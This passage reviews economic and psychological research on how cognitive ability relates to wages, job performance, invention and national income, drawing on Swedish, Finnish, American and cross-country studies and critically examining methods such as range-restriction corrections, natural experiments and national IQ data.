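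These returns can change over time. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, studied half a million Finnish men and found that the labour-market value of cognitive skills fell between 2001 and 2015, while that of non-cognitive skills rose. Extraversion accounted for the rise. The men's cognitive ability was presumably as good in 2015 as in 2001, so the change must have come from what skills employers wanted or how many other people had them. In Sweden, by contrast, the effect of cognitive ability on earnings stayed about the same over 25 years.

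### Whether the gain flattens

Lindqvist and Vestman find that each further standard deviation of intelligence adds more to pay than the one before. In their model, moving from two standard deviations below the mean to one below raises wages by about 5%, whereas moving from one above to two above raises them by about 14%. These percentages assume that ability follows a bell curve. Spacing the scores differently would change the shape of the relationship between ability and wages, so the result is better evidence against an early plateau than for any particular shape.

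In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for a point beyond which more ability stops helping or does harm, which popular accounts sometimes place at an IQ of 100 or 120. They used data on education, work, health and social life from four studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Most outcomes either rose roughly in a straight line with ability measured in youth or had practically no relation to it. Nearly all the departures from a straight line were too small to matter in practice. A separate survey by Clearer Thinking found mostly similar results, with correlations that differed little between people of low, average and high IQ, except on a score for being a good employee.

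A straight line can be a fair description, and so can Lindqvist and Vestman's steepening curve. Their model explained 29.4% of the variance in wages with straight lines, and only 30.1% when it also allowed for curves and for the two abilities reinforcing each other. A curve can therefore add almost nothing to overall fit even when the return roughly triples from one end of the range to the other.

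Neither study has much data on exceptional ability. If scores follow the bell curve, a sample of 48,558 people contains about 1,100 with an IQ above 130 and about 65 above 145. The sample is large enough to reject a plateau at 120, but 65 people spread over four studies are too few to show how outcomes vary with ability above 145.

### The dispute over top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seemed to show that ability stops rising with pay among the highest-paid Swedes. It used military test scores and wage records for 59,000 men. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University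 (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

The sociologists had predicted this from theories in which family background and early advantages matter most at the top. They suggest in the University of Amsterdam (2023) announcement that luck probably plays a major role too.

Keuschnigg and colleagues measured average ability at each wage, so their results don't show that an IQ above 115 adds nothing to pay. Returns to intelligence depend on the average wage at each level of ability, which can follow a quite different pattern, as an invented example with 100 men at each of three ability levels shows.

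| Ability level | Men earning €30,000 | Men earning €60,000 | Men earning €150,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 15 | 5 | €40,500 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | €54,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 65 | 15 | €67,500 |
| Average ability at this wage | 1.60 | 2.42 | 2.33 | |

Each step up in ability adds €13,500 to average pay, and the ablest men are three times as likely as the least able to earn €150,000. Yet the men who earn €150,000 are slightly less able, on average, than those who earn €60,000, because ability predicts who reaches €60,000 better than it predicts who goes on from there to €150,000. Average ability can therefore plateau at high wages whether the returns to ability stay steady or stop.

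**Test ceilings.** The Swedish test scores each man from 1 to 9. On a standard nine-point scale, everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean gets a 9, so an IQ of 127 gets the same score as an IQ of 160. This could hide rising ability among top earners if nearly all of them scored 9, but their average is far below that. The share of 9s also falls steeply among the top 3% of Swedish earners, which a ceiling cannot explain. Because of the ceiling, the study cannot show how pay changes between an IQ of 127 and one of 160.

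**Occupational choice.** Able people don't always choose the work that pays most. If many of the most able men become professors or engineers while the highest salaries go to executives, average ability will level off near the top of the pay scale. The managers in Lindqvist and Vestman's study fit this pattern, since they score about the same as skilled workers on the cognitive test and higher in the interview. High pay can also come from the industry rather than the worker. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (2018), Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg find that the very large rise in Swedish finance pay came without any improvement in workers' talent, even at the top.

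These explanations are less persuasive because the plateau does not appear in Finland, a similar country. The economist Marko Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish military and tax records, measuring earnings between the ages of 35 and 45 as the Swedish study had. The pattern is very similar in the two countries for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, average ability in Finland rises faster instead of levelling off. Finns at the 80th percentile of earnings were at the 60th percentile of ability on average, those at the 90th were at the 68th, and the top 1% were at the 80th. The share of men with the highest test score also kept rising, to 29% among the top 1% of earners.

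Terviö also measured the reverse relationship, average earnings at each level of ability. Earnings rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly more steeply above that, so this direct test found no plateau in the returns to ability in Finland.

The Finnish data have flaws, but the obvious ones do not explain the difference. Statistics Finland replaces the highest wages with a single typical value, which would tend to flatten the relation at the top. Terviö weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible, which might have exaggerated the relation, but the army's own nine-point score gave nearly the same shape. The test records cover only 80% of native-born men, compared with 94% in Sweden. But coverage was about as good for top earners as for the rest of the upper half, so the missing men would have to be very unusual to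 matter.

Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later compared Finland and Norway. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that the two countries are very similar and that the relation between ability and earnings is steepest in the upper tail in both directions. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but almost no top earner had a very low score, so ability was closer to necessary than sufficient for top pay.

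Why Sweden differs is unknown. A blog post by persistentruminator, *IQ & Income*, suggests that the plateau fades later in men's careers, but both studies measured earnings at the same ages, so this can't explain why their main results differ. Terviö wonders whether countries separate wages from capital income differently. This could matter a lot, because ability strongly predicts dividends in Sweden. If the ablest Swedish business owners pay themselves in dividends, a study of wages would miss much of their income. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would not obviously explain why ability also levels off with prestige.

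A general plateau in returns is unlikely, because evidence from two countries, including a direct test of earnings by ability, contradicts the Swedish finding. The Swedish study is still useful for showing that the best-paid people aren't necessarily the cleverest. Even in Finland, the average man in the top 1% of earners outscored only about four-fifths of conscripts.

### Ability and job performance

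Pay is an indirect measure of what a worker contributes, since it also depends on bargaining, credentials and industry. Psychologists who study hiring measure job performance itself, often through supervisors' ratings. They call the correlation between a test score and later performance the test's validity.

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at about 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to about 0.31 by changing the correction for range restriction. This reduced the share of variance in performance attributed to ability from 26% to about 10%.

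Researchers need the correction because they can observe performance only among people who got the job, who may vary less in ability than the applicants did. The usual formula for the correlation among applicants is

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among workers and u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among workers. Suppose r is 0.31. If applicants and workers vary equally, u is 1 and the correlation stays at 0.31. If applicants vary 1.5 times as much, it rises to 0.44, and if they vary 1.8 times as much, to 0.51. A guess about people who were never hired can therefore produce the whole difference between the two published figures.

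The right value of u depends on how the workers got their jobs. If a firm hired people by their test scores, its workers' scores will vary much less than its applicants' did, and a large correction is appropriate. But if it tests existing staff whom it hired in other ways, their scores may vary nearly as much as the applicants' did, and a large correction would overstate how well the test predicts job performance. A single correction for all studies is therefore hard to defend unless researchers know how each group of workers was hired.

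To estimate the financial gain from a given validity, an employer also needs to know how much output varies between workers. The expected gain from hiring someone one standard deviation higher in ability is the validity multiplied by the standard deviation of output. The next table assumes that the standard deviation of output is 20% of the average in a simple job and 50% in a complex one.

| Job | Average yearly output | Standard deviation of output | Gain at validity 0.51 | Gain at validity 0.31 |
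|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5,100 | $3,100 |
| Complex | $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,500 | $15,500 |

Using the lower validity cuts the gain by about 40% in either job. But the type of job matters more than the validity, since the gain in the complex job at 0.31 is still three times the gain in the simple job at 0.51. The true difference between the jobs is probably larger, because the example uses the same validity for both. Lindqvist and Vestman cite later work by Schmidt and Hunter showing that ability matters more in more complex jobs, which agrees with their own wage figures for skilled and unskilled workers.

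The dispute makes less difference to the value of each extra IQ point, because range restriction doesn't change that value. A larger correction implies that applicants vary more in IQ, so a person one standard deviation above the average applicant is ahead by more points. Much of the extra $10,000 in the complex job would come from those points.

Each tenfold increase in the number of applicants also adds less than the one before. The best scorer among 10 random applicants is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With a validity of 0.31, they would add about $24,000, $39,000 and $50,000 a year in the complex job. The gains shrink even though the calculation assumes that output rises linearly with ability, because high scorers are rare and a firm can hire each of them only once. A developer with a better AI model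 can run it in every such job at the same time, so this source of diminishing returns would not apply.

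## Natural experiments and comparisons between countries

Swedish men who scored one standard deviation higher on the army's cognitive test earned roughly 9 to 20% more, depending on whether the study measured wages or annual earnings. Raising a man's ability by the same amount might increase his pay by more or less than that. Researchers can better estimate this effect by studying events that changed children's abilities for reasons outside the children's control, such as the removal of lead from petrol.

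### Why the correlation can mislead

The correlation between test scores and pay may overstate the effect of ability because prosperous parents and poor health in childhood can influence both. For example, an illness that harms the brain may also leave an adult with less energy for work, so the lower test score may not account for the whole loss of pay. Schooling also raises test scores, and it provides qualifications that employers pay for.

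Measurement error has the opposite effect. If real differences in ability account for 90% of the variance in test scores and chance for the rest, a true gain of 10% per standard deviation shows up as 9%. If they account for only 60%, it shows up as 6%. The biases could cancel out, or either could be larger, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

A natural experiment is an event that changes ability in some people but not in others who are otherwise similar. Dividing the change in earnings by the change in ability gives the return to ability. If an event raised IQ by 3 points and earnings by 2%, the return would be 10% for 15 points. But this estimate is valid only if the event affected earnings through ability alone. If it also made people healthier or more persistent, the estimate wrongly includes the earnings gained from those changes.

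### Lead in petrol

Lead is most harmful to babies and toddlers, whose brains are developing fast and whose bodies absorb more of it. Sweden cut the maximum lead content of petrol by 80% between 1973 and 1981. Children in neighbourhoods that started with much more lead in the air gained more from the cut. *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2017) used these differences between neighbourhoods to compare about 800,000 children followed from birth.

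They measured exposure using moss, which has no roots and so takes in lead only from the air. They then compared children born in the same neighbourhood at different times, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the neighbourhood. Children with less exposure got better grades, were more likely to finish high school and were less likely to have a criminal conviction before age 25. The effects were stronger for boys. Reducing blood lead from 10 to 5 micrograms per decilitre raised the probability of finishing high school by 10% and lowered convictions for property crime by 3 percentage points. Below a threshold somewhere between 3 and 5 micrograms, further reductions made little difference.

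The timing supports a causal interpretation. The limit on lead in regular petrol fell from 0.4 to 0.15 grams per litre in January 1980. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead, boys' school results began to improve with those born in 1979, who were about one year old when the limit fell. In cleaner neighbourhoods, boys' results hardly changed. A general improvement in Swedish schools would not have produced this pattern.

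The men's military tests showed no clear relation between lead and cognitive ability, which makes this less useful as a natural experiment on intelligence. Their scores from the interview with a psychologist did change with lead exposure, particularly for persistence, emotional stability and social maturity. The boys seem to have done better at school because they were calmer and more persistent, so anyone using school grades as a substitute for an intelligence test would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

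Earlier and later versions of this research differ on whether lead exposure affects success at work. *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure* (Nilsson, 2009) reported that lower exposure improved both cognitive ability and success at work. The 2017 paper, which merged that study with another and revised both substantially, found little evidence of an effect on earnings at ages 29 to 40. Many of these people had only recently started their careers, since the average Swede completes a first degree at 29. The published article, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2020), attributes a "sizeable share" of the effect on crime and education to non-cognitive skills, so the rest may have other causes.

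The later versions deserve more weight, and they show no clear change in ability. Calculating a return to intelligence requires dividing by that change, so they can't provide one. They also concern low exposure. Damage to intelligence is much more plausible at levels like those in one American study from the 1970s, which compared children averaging 48 micrograms with children averaging 27.

### Iodine in salt

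Iodine is a better candidate because a shortage in early pregnancy permanently lowers the child's IQ. Until the 1920s, people in parts of the northern United States got too little iodine from their food and water. Iodized salt reached Michigan's grocers in May 1924, and the Morton Salt Company began selling it nationwide a few months later. By 1930, iodized salt outsold plain salt eight to one.

Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, looked for the effect of iodised salt in American military records from the Second World War. In places that had been short of iodine, men born after salt was iodised were more likely to enter the Air Force, which took recruits with high scores on the army's classification test. From this, Feyrer and his colleagues estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points among those who had been most deficient.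 That is a very large gain, but the estimate is indirect because it relies on where the army placed men.

In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of iodised salt on incomes. They compared Americans born in 1920–23, before salt was iodised, with those born in 1928–31, when most families used iodised salt. They expected incomes to improve more in states where army doctors had found more goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland caused by iodine deficiency. Everyone in the study had access to iodised salt by late childhood, so the comparison isolates the effect of iodine before birth. Among people born earlier, trends in the states with more goitre were no different from those elsewhere, and the main results held when the researchers allowed for malaria, hookworm, the Depression and wartime mobilisation.

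In states where goitre was fairly common, iodised salt raised total income by 11% and the share of people in the labour force by 0.68 percentage points, relative to states where goitre was fairly rare. Women accounted for most of both gains. Among people who had work, income rose by only about 1%.

Much of the 11% gain could come from how the researchers' formula treats women who started work. Zero has no logarithm, so to include people with no income, the researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large incomes and equals zero at zero. A 1% raise adds 0.01 to this measure, but going from no income to $10,000 adds 9.9. If 1.1 in every 100 women went from no income to $10,000 and nothing else changed, the measure would rise by 0.11, which would be interpreted as an 11% gain. Yet average income would rise by only $110 per woman, or 1.3% of the $8,690 that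 women in the sample received on average.

The 1% gain among working men is roughly what the ordinary correlation between IQ and pay would predict, as far as anyone can tell without knowing the average gain in IQ. Adhvaryu and colleagues describe the change in men's outcomes as small, but only the most deficient gained 15 IQ points. If they were one boy in ten in a high-goitre state, the average gain would be 1.5 points, and the Swedish wage figures would predict a pay rise of about 0.9%. If they were one in four, the prediction would be 2.2%. In Switzerland, where Dimitra Politi found that iodised salt raised incomes, men born after its introduction also moved out of physical work and into more mentally demanding occupations.

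Women's results depended heavily on the labour market. About 91% of the men were in the labour force, compared with 45% of the women, so extra ability could bring many more women than men into work. The affected women also married nearly three months later, to better-educated and better-paid men. Marrying later may have kept some of them in work. By their forties and fifties, they were no more likely to have jobs than other women.

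A Swedish programme for infant health had similarly unequal results. In *Infant Health, Cognitive Performance and Earnings* (2022), Bhalotra, Karlsson and colleagues found that it raised the primary school test scores of both boys and girls, but that only girls later earned more. Part of the reason may be that only girls became more likely to score in the top fifth. Bhalotra, Karlsson and colleagues also credit the opportunities open to women at the time. Access to jobs is a complement to ability, meaning that ability raises earnings more when employers will hire the people who have it.

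The findings on employment are more reliable than those on education. An early draft, *Salt Iodization and the Enfranchisement of the American Worker* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2015), reported that iodised salt reduced schooling by 0.09 years and that the new jobs were mostly low-skilled. Their 2018 draft reported that it increased schooling by about two weeks. The gain in labour force participation barely changed between drafts, and their published article (2020) repeats the 11% and 0.68 points.

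### Extra years at school

Schooling provides the most evidence that outside events can raise test scores. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, and found that an extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The gain depended on the stage of education and the method, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* explains.

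| Extra year | Who is compared | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | Children born just before and just after the cut-off date | 5.23 |
| One more year of basic education | People who did and did not have to stay longer | 2.06 |
| One more year of higher education | People with similar earlier test scores | 1.20 |

The first figure, 5 points, is large partly because the children who start school later have not yet had the same lessons. They will have them a year later, so the difference may not last into adulthood.

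A Norwegian reform gives a better idea of the lasting effect. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. The army tested men at 19, several years after the extra schooling. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each additional year, based on data from more than 100,000 of these men.

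The figure for higher education is the least secure, because students choose whether to go to university. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing people with equal scores on an earlier test, but random error in that test can look like an effect of education. Suppose that future students have an average true ability of 115 and everyone else 100, and that a fifth of the variance in test scores within each group is due to chance. Among people who score 110, the future students will have an average true ability of 111 and the others 108, because chance will more often have lowered the future students' scores and raised the others'. A second test years later will then show an average gap of 3 points even if university had no effect. Spread over a three-year degree, that is 1 point a year, or most of the 1.20 in the table.

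It is also unclear which abilities school improves. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* lists several possibilities, including knowledge, better problem-solving strategies and skill at taking tests. Employers would pay for knowledge and problem-solving strategies but have little use for test-taking skill.

An extra year of school changes more than ability, so any rise in earnings can't all be credited to ability. Pupils also gain qualifications, useful knowledge, habits and friends. At the Swedish rate of 8.9% higher wages per standard deviation, a gain of 3.7 IQ points is worth about 2.2%. If the extra year raised wages by 7%, greater ability would account for less than a third of that. At the larger Swedish rate for annual earnings, the same gain would be worth nearly 5%. Schooling studies are good evidence that ability can change, but they can't by themselves show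 how much that change adds to earnings.

### Brothers, sisters and genes

Comparing brothers removes the influence of everything they share, such as their parents' income and the town they grew up in. When Bastani and colleagues did this in Sweden, the estimated effect of ability on earnings fell by 22%, so family background may account for about a fifth of the original relation.

The true share may be smaller, because comparisons between brothers magnify measurement error. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so the difference between them is small, but the errors in their test scores are no smaller than other people's. If error makes up 10% of the variance in scores and brothers' scores correlate at 0.5, error makes up 20% of the variance in the difference between their scores. The estimated effect would then fall by 11% even if family background had no influence. On these assumptions,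 about half of the Swedish fall could be due to error.

Sibling comparisons can mislead in the other direction too. A serious illness at age five might lower both the test score and the later income of only one brother. Parents may also give more help to the abler child, or to the one who is struggling. The comparison controls for much of family background but cannot show that the remaining difference comes from ability.

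Mendelian randomisation is a genetic method that uses the fact that chance determines which variants of each gene a child inherits from each parent. Some variants are slightly more common in people with high test scores. If these variants are also more common in people with high incomes, that suggests ability raises income, since a person's income can't change their genes.

*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* applies the method to schooling, and finds that intelligence and education each increase the other, to a similar degree. Each additional year of schooling raised intelligence by about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, well within Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's range. This result agrees with studies that use quite different methods, which makes both more believable.

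Income is harder to study in this way. A variant that raises test scores may also improve health or self-control, which is the same problem as with leaded petrol. Parents who carry the variant may also use the resulting advantages to help their children, who tend to carry it too. Comparing siblings with different variants deals with the second problem but not the first. A genetic effect on income also doesn't have to involve any skill. In a country where employers discriminate by skin colour, genes for skin colour would predict income, even though they don't make anyone better at a job.

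### Why a nation's ability might matter more

All these studies compare people within one country, so they miss any benefit that ability brings to everyone there. Suppose that an extra 15 IQ points raises a person's own income by 10%, and that an extra 15 points in the national average raises everyone's income by 50%. A study within one country would find only the 10%, because everyone there shares the same national average. A comparison of two countries whose averages differ by 15 points would find a 65% difference in income (1.10 × 1.50 = 1.65).

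In *Hive Mind*, Jones argues that a nation's IQ matters much more than a person's own. He calls the link between national test scores and income per person strong, a word he also uses for the similarity in body mass index between identical twins raised apart. The link between a person's own ability and income is much weaker.

The stronger correlation between countries is not good evidence for his argument, because averaging would produce it anyway. If each IQ point added 1% to a person's income everywhere and the national average IQ had no further effect, luck would still make the correlation between individuals' IQ and income weak. Luck averages out across the millions of people in a country, so the correlation between national averages could be nearly perfect.

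The size of the income gaps is better evidence. Even if each 15 points raised earnings by 20%, the highest Swedish figure, a national difference of 30 points would make one country only 44% richer than the other. The richest countries have well over ten times the income per person of the poorest. The returns that individuals get from their own ability are far too small to explain this gap, so the rest must come from either the kind of shared benefit Jones describes or causes other than ability.

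Jones proposes several ways in which a population's ability could benefit everyone: cooperation, saving, politics and teamwork.

**Cooperation.** Suppose two traders each gain 3 from every honest deal. A trader who cheats gains 5 on that deal but only 1 on each later one, because the other no longer trusts him. Over ten deals, honesty earns 30 and cheating from the start earns 14. People who think ahead will see this and keep their word, and the whole country benefits from trading with less suspicion. But if the two will meet only once, cheating earns more, and a clever trader will see that too. Good courts and stable businesses make repeated dealings more common, so prosperity can produce cooperation as well as result from it.

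**Saving.** More patient people save more, and their savings pay for more machines and buildings. In the standard growth model, with capital earning a third of national income, doubling the saving rate eventually raises income per person by about 41%. That is a substantial gain, but small compared with a tenfold income gap between countries. Higher income also leads to more saving, because it is easier to save when you have money left after buying food.

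Policy can change much faster than ability. North and South Korea were one country until 1945 and now have vastly different incomes. China's income per person has grown more than tenfold since the late 1970s, and nobody thinks its people's intelligence rose at anything like that rate. Institutions can evidently keep an able population poor for decades. Ability may still help a country get good institutions, for example if voters who understand economic policy choose better governments, but a few countries' histories aren't enough to show how much it helps.

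Kremer's model, in which one mistake ruins the product, explains how a worker's output can depend on the skill of colleagues. This fits the experience of migrants, who often earn several times as much for similar work as soon as they move from a poor country to a rich one. Their ability has not changed, so something about the place must be responsible. The pay rise alone doesn't show whether the cause is abler colleagues, better equipment, reliable electricity or customers with more money.

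### Which way the causation runs

The natural experiments create a problem for the national comparison, because they show how wealth can raise test scores by paying for longer schooling. If people in a rich country spend eight more years in education than people in a poor one, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's range of 1 to 5 IQ points a year implies a difference of 8 to 40 points. This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, since later years seem to add less than earlier ones, but even 8 points is a big difference between national averages.

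Iodine deficiency adds to the problem. Adhvaryu and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that nearly two billion people, a third of the world's population, lacked adequate iodine. Lead exposure is also still common. Grönqvist and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that 49% of the world's children have more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, although the Swedish results cast doubt on how much low exposure affects cognitive scores. Governments with money and competent officials can fix both iodine deficiency and lead exposure.

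None of this refutes Jones. Higher scores might make a country richer, and the extra wealth might then raise scores further through better schools and health. In that case, a policy that improved children's brains would raise incomes, which would then raise scores again. But a simple comparison of national scores and incomes combines both effects, so it will overstate how much ability raises income.

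The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann instead link countries' results in international school tests to economic growth. This approach is better in one respect, because being rich already does not automatically make a country grow quickly. Differences in growth also compound, so an advantage of one percentage point a year would leave a country 49% richer after 40 years, and 170% richer after a century, than it would otherwise have been.

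Growth comparisons still have a timing problem. If pupils sit the tests in the same decades as the economic growth, the growth may have paid for the better schools. A government that runs its schools well may also run its economy well, so good government may explain both the high scores and the growth. Even perfect tests would leave only about 200 countries to compare, and neighbours such as Norway and Sweden have so much in common that they hardly count as independent cases.

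### The trouble with national IQ data

National IQ figures are much less reliable than the results of international school tests, in which pupils chosen to represent each country answer similar questions. The psychologist Richard Lynn compiled the best-known collections of national IQs from whatever studies he could find, many of them small or limited to particular schools or towns. Where he had no test results for a country, he estimated its IQ from the figures for neighbouring countries.

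Neighbouring countries tend to have similar incomes, so giving an untested country its neighbour's score adds a data point that fits the pattern between scores and income, even though nobody there was tested. Researchers who then report a correlation across all the countries are partly counting the same evidence twice. Random errors in the scores would make the relation look weaker than it is, but errors related to income, such as those from using badly nourished or barely schooled samples in poor countries, make it look stronger.

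The tests may also measure different things in different places. Jones notes that psychologists often use Raven's matrices, which are visual puzzles, because they seem less tied to culture than questions on vocabulary or history. Most children in rich countries don't practise such puzzles at school, but they spend years looking at diagrams and multiple-choice questions. A child who has never held a pencil may struggle with the format as much as with the reasoning.

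In his first chapter, Jones defends IQ tests as a rough measure of intelligence, but only in rich countries, where the people tested are reasonably healthy and have some prospect of a real education. The national comparison depends heavily on countries where many people lack both good health and that prospect. If a score of 80 in such a country partly reflects unfamiliarity with tests, it understates what people there can do at work, and the gap between national scores is wider than the gap in ability.

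## Exceptional ability, invention and scientific discovery

Ordinary samples contain too few exceptionally able people to show much about the top of the ability range, so some psychologists have sought out the most able children and followed them into adulthood. Their studies are relevant to Amodei's hopes for biology, which rest partly on his observation that a tiny number of scientists make the major discoveries.

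### Differences within the top 1%

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He found its participants by giving children aged 13 or younger the SAT, which American universities use to choose among applicants of about 17. The test is hard enough to separate children who would all get full marks at school, so it avoids the low ceiling of the Swedish army test.

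Stanley's successors, Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, took the children whose maths scores put them in the top 1% for their age and divided them into quarters by score. Decades later, people from the top quarter were more likely than those from the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication or a patent. The bottom quarter also did far better than the general population. These results do not suggest that ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120.

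The top 1% covers a wide range of ability. On a bell curve scaled like IQ, its bottom quarter lies between about 135 and 136.5, while its top quarter starts at 142 and averages about 147. The two groups differ by about 11 points on average, enough to produce visible differences in careers.

Higher scorers may also have had keener parents, more encouragement from teachers and places at better universities. Benbow and Lubinski's team partly controlled for this by comparing participants with the same level of degree. The higher scorers still produced more papers and patents, so degree level alone can't explain the difference. The type of ability also mattered, which a single score for general ability would not show. Participants who were much better at maths than at verbal reasoning tended towards science and patents, while those with the opposite profile tended towards the humanities and books.

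### Why Terman's gifted children seemed to disappoint

In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian schoolchildren with very high IQs. Most had comfortable careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom his team tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Kording and Marinescu cite Terman's follow-up as a sign of diminishing returns, because people with higher IQs were not proportionately more successful.

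Nobel Prizes are too rare for a study of 1,500 very able people to test whether high ability matters for scientific discovery. Suppose that one person in a million wins a science prize and that every winner comes from the ablest 1%. Each member of that 1% then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, so a group of 1,500 of them would have 0.15 winners on average and an 86% chance of having none, even though high ability is necessary in this example.

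The two rejections suggest that a single childhood test is a poor way to pick future laureates, but they don't show that laureates have ordinary intelligence. If chance accounts for a tenth of the variance in scores, a child with a true IQ of 143 will miss a cut-off of 140 about a quarter of the time. Terman's test also relied heavily on language, which may have counted against two future physicists.

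Much of the contrast with Stanley's study comes from the choice of outcome. Groups of 750 people are large enough to reveal a doubled rate of patents, but not a doubled rate of Nobel Prizes. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other hold patents, the counts will be about 38 and 75, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. If each person's chance of a Nobel Prize is 1 in 20,000 in one group and 1 in 10,000 in the other, neither group is likely to have a winner.

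Terman also compared the most and least successful men in his group. Their childhood IQs differed little, but the successful men had more drive and came from better-educated families. Range restriction weakens this evidence, since every man had passed the same high IQ cut-off. Still, it suggests that at this level of ability, success depends largely on other factors. Many of the women in the group never had the chance to succeed professionally, because few professions welcomed them.

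### Olympiad contestants from rich and poor countries

The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied an even more select group, the contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country sends up to six of its best young mathematicians, all still at school, to try to solve six very hard problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants' scores to their later careers and found that, even within this group, those with higher scores published more mathematics and received more citations.

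Contestants from poorer countries produced considerably less mathematics than contestants from richer countries with the same score. Differences in coaching make this gap more striking, because a pupil who matches a well-coached rival despite having little coaching probably has more talent, and should go on to do better if talent were all that counted. Some of these people may have chosen well-paid work in software or finance, where their talent was still useful. Others presumably never reached a university where they could do research.

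### Inventors and their parents

Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues combined data on Finnish men's IQ scores from military tests, their patents and their parents' incomes. Men with higher IQs were much more likely to become inventors. Sons of richer fathers were too, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared men with similar IQs and similarly educated parents. Among brothers close in age, those with higher IQs were also more likely to become inventors.

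Family background plays a bigger role in American data. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records and found that children of rich parents were far more likely to become inventors than other children. Among pupils in New York City, maths scores from about age eight explained less than half of the gap. Children with top scores seldom became inventors if their parents were poor.

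Bell and colleagues attribute much of the rest to exposure, meaning contact with inventors. Children who grew up among inventors in a particular technology were more likely to invent in that same technology. Girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors included women. Neither general ability nor a rich neighbourhood with good schools can explain this pattern, since neither would steer a child towards medical devices rather than computers.

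The two countries may really differ, because Finnish universities charge no fees and Finnish schools are more alike. The age at testing also matters. By the time a man takes an army test, his family has had nearly two decades to influence his score, so comparing men with equal IQs counts some of that influence as ability. Testing at age eight reduces this problem, because more of the parents' influence is still to come.

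If ability and exposure to inventors are complements, a country can get more inventors without its children becoming more able. Suppose 100,000 children have the ability to invent and 30,000 of them grow up near inventors. If 10 in 1,000 of the exposed children and 1 in 1,000 of the others become inventors, the total is 370. Doubling the number of able children, with the same share exposed, would raise the total to 740. Exposing all of the original 100,000 would raise it to 1,000.

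### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Studies of individuals find steady or rising returns to ability, but studies of whole fields seem to find falling returns. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as the growth rate of some quantity divided by the number of researchers working to increase it. They examined computer chips, crop yields, medicine and the economy as a whole, and generally found that the number of researchers has risen steeply while growth has stayed the same or slowed. For example, if it takes ten times as many researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate, research productivity has fallen by 90%.

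This measure is demanding because it counts percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip counts as the same achievement whether it means adding a thousand or a billion. Judged by the number of transistors added, researchers have become vastly more productive. But living standards are usually compared in percentages too, so the fall in research productivity matters to anyone who hopes for faster economic growth.

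Another economist, Benjamin Jones, attributes part of the decline to a "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Researchers who retire at 65 and start at 30 instead of 25 lose an eighth of their working lives. Specialisation also makes it harder to combine ideas from different fields, because a person has to know both ideas to combine them.

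Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had also become less disruptive. They scored each paper using later papers that cite it or the works in its reference list. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the scored paper, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the earlier works. The score is the average of these values, so six papers at +1, two at −1 and two at 0 give 0.4. A high score suggests that a paper made its predecessors unnecessary. The average score has fallen for decades.

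Critics think much of this fall comes from the data. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show that later papers cite those references too, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in old records, which makes older science look more disruptive. Reference lists have also grown, and later papers that cite a paper with 50 references are more likely to cite one of those references too than if it had 5, which lowers its score. Park and colleagues maintain that a decline remains after allowing for missing references. Even so, the index is weaker evidence than the number of researchers needed to improve chips, which doesn't depend on citation habits.

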